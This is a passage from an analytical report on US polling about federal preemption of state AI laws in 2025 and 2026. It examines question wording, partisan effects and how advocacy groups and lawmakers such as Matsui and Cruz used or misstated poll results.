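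One of those arguments did worse when it named particular states. In November, Morning Consult showed about half the sample a statement that individual states should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed while 17% disagreed. The other half saw the same statement about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed while 23% disagreed. The fall in agreement could be chance, but the rise in disagreement is probably real, perhaps because Californians and Texans, or people who like how those states are run, had a reason to object.

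In a December Fox News survey, registered voters favoured caution over speed even when the question raised competition with China. When made to choose, 8 in 10 favoured careful development of AI and only 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The same voters were divided over who should regulate AI.

When Tavern asked all voters about state AI laws without naming a politician, 30% of Democrats said states should not be allowed to make them. When it named Trump and asked what Democratic leaders should do, only 14% of Democrats wanted them to support the bill. Because the second question also asked about leaders, Trump's name may not explain the whole difference. The answers also depended on the choices offered. When asked whether their leaders should "work hard to block" the policy or seek a compromise with the Trump administration, 56% of Democrats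 chose blocking and 30% chose compromise.

A later Tavern question shows the same pull on Republicans. It explained that Republicans wanted preemption in the defence bill and Democrats did not, and gave each party's argument. The Republican one was that progress in AI is essential to national security. Net support for the states' side changed as follows:

| Group | No party named | Parties and arguments given |
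|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +27 | +49 |
| Independents | +20 | +26 |
| Republicans | +6 | −12 |

Everyone read the same two arguments, but mainly partisans changed their answers, each moving towards their own party. If the arguments had caused most of the change, independents should have moved too. By this point the number of respondents had fallen from 2,257 to 1,842, apparently because people gave up on a long survey, so a little of the change may be due to who was left. Even so, Republicans' opposition to preemption in Tavern's first question looks fragile, because it disappeared once they learned that preemption was their party's policy.

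### When a federal standard is the alternative

TechNet's question did not offer a federal minimum that states can exceed. Tavern asked the 1,529 people still answering near the end of its survey to choose between "a single national standard for artificial intelligence regulation" under which states could not "pass additional regulations beyond that" and a minimum federal standard that states could add to. Respondents preferred the minimum by 53% to 34%, with 13% unsure, but Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%.

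In the same week, 71% of TechNet's respondents and 34% of Tavern's chose one national policy. The two results are compatible, because a voter who wants a federal minimum plus state rules may well find one policy closer to that view than fifty. TechNet's June survey gives some support for this reading, since 70% agreed that national standards would help with compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", which a voter could believe while still opposing the moratorium.

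In its last question, Tavern told respondents that some people thought blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Even then, 56% said states should still be able to add rules, while 31% said it would make sense to stop them. Republicans narrowly sided with the states, by 44% to 40%, right after preferring a single standard. Their answers changed so readily that neither result deserves much weight.

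The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for government action on AI risks, asked about timing instead. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. They chose among three positions:

- "States should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation." 50% chose this.
- "States should be allowed to set their own AI regulations." 20% chose this.
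- "States should not be allowed to regulate AI." 16% chose this.

The other 14% were not sure. The temporary role for states was the most popular answer in every party. Among Republicans, 47% chose it and 20% chose a ban.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) adds the first two answers together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is a fair reading of opinion on a moratorium like the one of 2025. But it is equally valid to add the first and third answers, which shows that 66% chose a position in which states either never regulate AI or stop once Congress has acted. The report calls preemption its "weakest-performing proposal", a label that fits only a ban on state regulation without federal legislation. Preemption as part of a federal AI law is closer to the answer that half the sample gave.

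In the same survey, support for banning new data centres depended heavily on the alternative offered. When respondents chose between banning them in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell 19 points to 38%, a far larger change than any that followed TechNet's arguments.

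Tavern's and the AI Policy Institute's results still differ on what should happen to state laws after Congress acts. In Tavern's survey, a majority wanted states to be able to go further than a federal standard. In the AI Policy Institute's, only 20% chose the option that let states set their own rules and did not mention Congress. Tavern's respondents could choose between a federal minimum with state additions and an end to state regulation once a federal standard passed. The AI Policy Institute did not offer the first of these options, so some voters who wanted federal and state rules side by side may have chosen the nearest answer, that states should act until Congress does.

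## How advocates and lawmakers used the polls

Opponents of preemption cited polls in press releases, letters to Congress and opinion articles throughout 2025. They usually copied the numbers correctly, but they were arguing about which government should write AI rules, and many of the polls were about whether AI needs rules.

### Public Citizen's compilation

Public Citizen issued its compilation while Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the defence bill. It lists 17 sets of results under four headings, with only one set under the preemption heading, from Echelon Insights' survey for Common Sense Media. The compilation omits the plainest question about the ten-year ban, which YouGov asked for the Institute for Family Studies in June, even though YouGov found less support for the ban than Echelon did.

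Public Citizen lists the Data for Progress and Accountable Tech result on election labels further down, among polls on specific regulations. It correctly reports the result as evidence that voters want a particular rule, not as evidence that they oppose preemption.

The survey asked whether AI companies should have to label content used to influence an election, but not whether a state or federal law should require it. Because a voter can support labels and still want only Congress to legislate on them, TechNet could quote the same 83% in favour of a single national labelling law. Echelon asked about the states, which a pollster has to do to learn whether voters want states to make the rules.

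The labelling result matters more if Congress blocks state laws and passes nothing in their place. Eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the House moratorium would have blocked twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*). Wisconsin, for example, requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Voters who wanted labels would have lost some existing ones. But this argument assumes that Congress would not pass its own labelling law, which no poll of voters can establish.

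Public Citizen opens by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which goes well beyond its evidence. Most of the polls it lists are about regulating AI. The one that comes closest to supporting the claim is an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In that survey, 57% rejected developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions, but only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it.

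### Demand Progress and the Democratic leaders

Demand Progress, an advocacy group not to be confused with Data for Progress, used polls throughout its campaign against preemption. Its October release, *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), was aimed at Ted Cruz. In the group's own poll, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that AI systems were safe before releasing them, and 57% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress, but neither result shows whether voters wanted states to regulate AI.

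In November Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 250 groups against putting preemption in the defence bill. Its policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said that "the only people who want to ban states from enacting AI safeguards" were technology executives and their political allies. But in Demand Progress's own Tavern Research poll that month, 35% of likely voters, including 30% of Democrats, sided against letting states make their own AI laws.

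On 1 December the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position on preemption, saying the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". Four days later, Demand Progress published the Tavern poll under a headline saying that voters wanted him and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to fight. In the poll, 57% of Democrats said they would think less favourably of the two men if they supported a preemption bill, and 61% said they would be less likely to support their own Democratic member of Congress for doing so.

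The poll supports the claim that Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose a bill Tavern had described as Trump's, but not the headline's broader reference to "voters", because only Democrats answered those questions.

The release omitted two results that bore more directly on the leaders' decision. Tavern had asked all respondents which party they would blame if the dispute delayed the military funding bill, and 49% chose the Republicans and 34% the Democrats. It also asked what Democrats should do if Republicans insisted on preemption, and respondents favored refusing to support the bill by 46% to 37%. Democratic respondents favored refusing by 71% to 15%. These figures, from Demand Progress' full results, suggest that Democratic leaders could have risked a fight, though more than 500 of the original respondents had left the survey before reaching these questions.

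In another, more threatening result that was omitted, half of the Democrats said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a Democratic member who supported the bill, while 28% said less likely. People are poor at predicting how one issue will affect their vote, so the result is better read as a measure of annoyance than as a forecast.

On 8 December, after Trump announced that he would sign an order on AI, Demand Progress used the poll again in *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025). Tavern had asked respondents about a bill in Congress, not about an order that would rely on lawsuits and conditions on federal grants.

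### Lawmakers' letters and articles

Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led two letters to congressional leaders, one of which cited polling well and the other badly. The good citation came in June 2025, when she and her colleagues listed voters among the moratorium's bipartisan opponents and cited the Echelon survey. That was fair, since Echelon had asked about the moratorium and found more Republicans against it than for it.

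Her letter of 26 November, which about 80 House Democrats signed, says that the American people "reject" the renewed plan. The only poll it cites is one by Gallup, in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Someone who wanted Congress to replace all state AI laws with one strict federal law would have been among the 80%. Five days before the letter, the Institute for Family Studies had published a poll on the defence bill plan itself, which 57% opposed. That poll would have been better evidence for the letter's claim.

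Ted Lieu was one of the letter's signatories. Data for Progress had polled on his idea for a federal AI agency in 2023, but the letter does not mention the result. Lieu evidently saw no conflict between wanting a federal regulator and opposing preemption.

Gonzalez and colleagues wrongly wrote that 82% of voters support a federal agency to regulate AI, crediting the AI Policy Institute. Public Citizen's compilation gives the institute's August 2023 figures as 56% in favour of an agency and 82% who did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The legislators probably mixed up the two. At the end of their article, they describe the 82% differently again, as the share of Americans "who think AI needs oversight". Even if the original claim were correct, support for a federal agency would be a weak argument for leaving AI regulation to the states.

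The National Women's Law Center Action Fund made a more careful claim. In a letter urging senators to remove the moratorium, it wrote that polls "consistently show" that voters want more government oversight of AI and technology companies, and linked to polls from Pew, the news site The Center Square and the AI Policy Institute. The Center Square's poll found that 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI, which supports the letter's claim. The case against the moratorium depends on the fund's separate point that no federal protections existed.

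Common Sense Media overstated its own poll. After the Senate vote, it and well over 100 other groups signed a letter that cited "4 in 5 of Americans" as part of the outcry against the moratorium and linked to the Echelon results. But 59% of Echelon's respondents had opposed the moratorium. The figure of about four in five comes from the share who agreed with statements defending state laws.

Some of the opponents' documents cite no polls. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published two lists of objections, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The first quotes the Institute for Family Studies on laws against deepfake pornography but leaves out the institute's poll. The second opens with 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. The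 Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) announced its opposition to the defence bill plan after a "survey" of its own members.

No member of Congress, hearing witness or coalition letter is known to have cited Data for Progress on AI. Accountable Tech had paid for or co-published several of the firm's AI surveys, and it helped run a petition against the moratorium that had more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). Even so, none of the letters described here uses those surveys, probably because Data for Progress had not asked about state laws and newer polls had.

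### How supporters of preemption responded

TechNet responded with its own polls. Its releases do not mention the surveys that found opposition to the moratorium, or explain why voters might oppose it but still prefer one national policy. In November, TechNet stressed bipartisan support for a national policy, which 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats chose after hearing TechNet's arguments.

The same release said Americans overwhelmingly preferred Congress to individual states as the leader on AI policy. Morning Consult's question does not support this, because it asked whether Congress, the president or "someone else" should make decisions about AI laws and did not list the states as an answer.

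Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on "outside interests". Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that he named China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups", but not the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him. After the vote, industry groups repeated their warnings about a patchwork of laws and competition with China.

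### Two district polls in 2026

In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, used polls to press two House members who were working on a bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. They were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan had signed both of Matsui's letters in 2025.

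The pollster PPP surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district on 14 and 15 May, and 637 in Trahan's on 19 and 20 May. The margins of error were 3.3 and 3.9 points, with no allowance for weighting. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) gives these results:

| Proposal, as the release describes it | Obernolte's district: opposed | Less likely to back a candidate who supports it | Trahan's district: opposed | Less likely to back a candidate who supports it |
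|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 43% | 63% | 58% |
| Weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 53% | 71% | 66% |
| Faster data centre permits that bypass local input | 60% | 56% | not reported | not reported |

The results support only the claim that a majority of likely voters in both districts disliked the idea of weaker AI laws. Critics describe the bill as "weakening" those laws, but the sponsors of a bill that sets a federal standard would not accept that description. The chatbot result also depends on a disputed reading of the bill. Tech Oversight argued that companies would exploit vague language to claim that chatbot laws regulate model development, but voters who heard only about weaker chatbot laws could not judge whether that was likely.

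The candidate figures are even less informative about elections. A Democrat in Obernolte's district who never planned to vote for him can truthfully answer "less likely", and the release does not break down the answers by party.

Tech Oversight also reported that 51% of respondents in Trahan's district had serious concerns about her backing policies favoured by technology executives who were funding Trump's campaign and his White House ballroom. In a Democratic member's district, such a question measures dislike of Trump at least as much as opinion on AI.

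### Whether the polls changed votes

No direct evidence has emerged that any of these polls changed a vote in Congress. They came too late for the House vote on the moratorium, because Common Sense Media published the Echelon results on 29 May, a week after the bill passed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said on 3 June that she would have opposed it if she had known it contained the moratorium. She did not mention public opinion.

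There is much better evidence that state officials influenced the Senate than that polls did. Brown and O'Brien describe weeks of criticism from governors and other state officials of both parties, including a letter from most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also describes opposition from conservative commentators, religious groups, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups, and neither account mentions a poll.

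Senators also had a financial reason to object that did not depend on polling. Axios reports that opponents of Cruz's version warned that states could lose access to the full $42 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million set aside for AI.

The decisive change came on 30 June, when Marsha Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Cruz. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" with her support. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, Blackburn said they had failed to find a compromise that would "protect our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals". She had appeared with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington at an online event against the moratorium on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Once she withdrew, even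 Cruz voted to remove the provision, though public opinion can't have shifted much overnight.

Other accounts emphasise pressure from the right. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* relays a claim that *War Room*, hosted by Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, helped persuade Blackburn. A source in Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* says Republican hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Polls may have made it easier for Republicans to act on that hostility. On 25 June the Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicised the Institute for Family Studies' finding that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. The citation was accurate and could have reassured a nervous senator, but it appeared alongside objections from the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, and members of the House Freedom Caucus, so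 its effect cannot be separated from theirs.

Politicians also read private polls and rarely cite polls to explain their votes, so the lack of any mention in the press accounts is weak evidence that polls had no effect. Later events are better evidence that their influence was limited. House Republican leaders revived preemption despite the Institute for Family Studies' June poll result, and Trump signed his executive order despite its November one. The institute complained in November that Congress and the White House kept pursuing preemption although they knew it was unpopular, but it offered no proof of what they knew.
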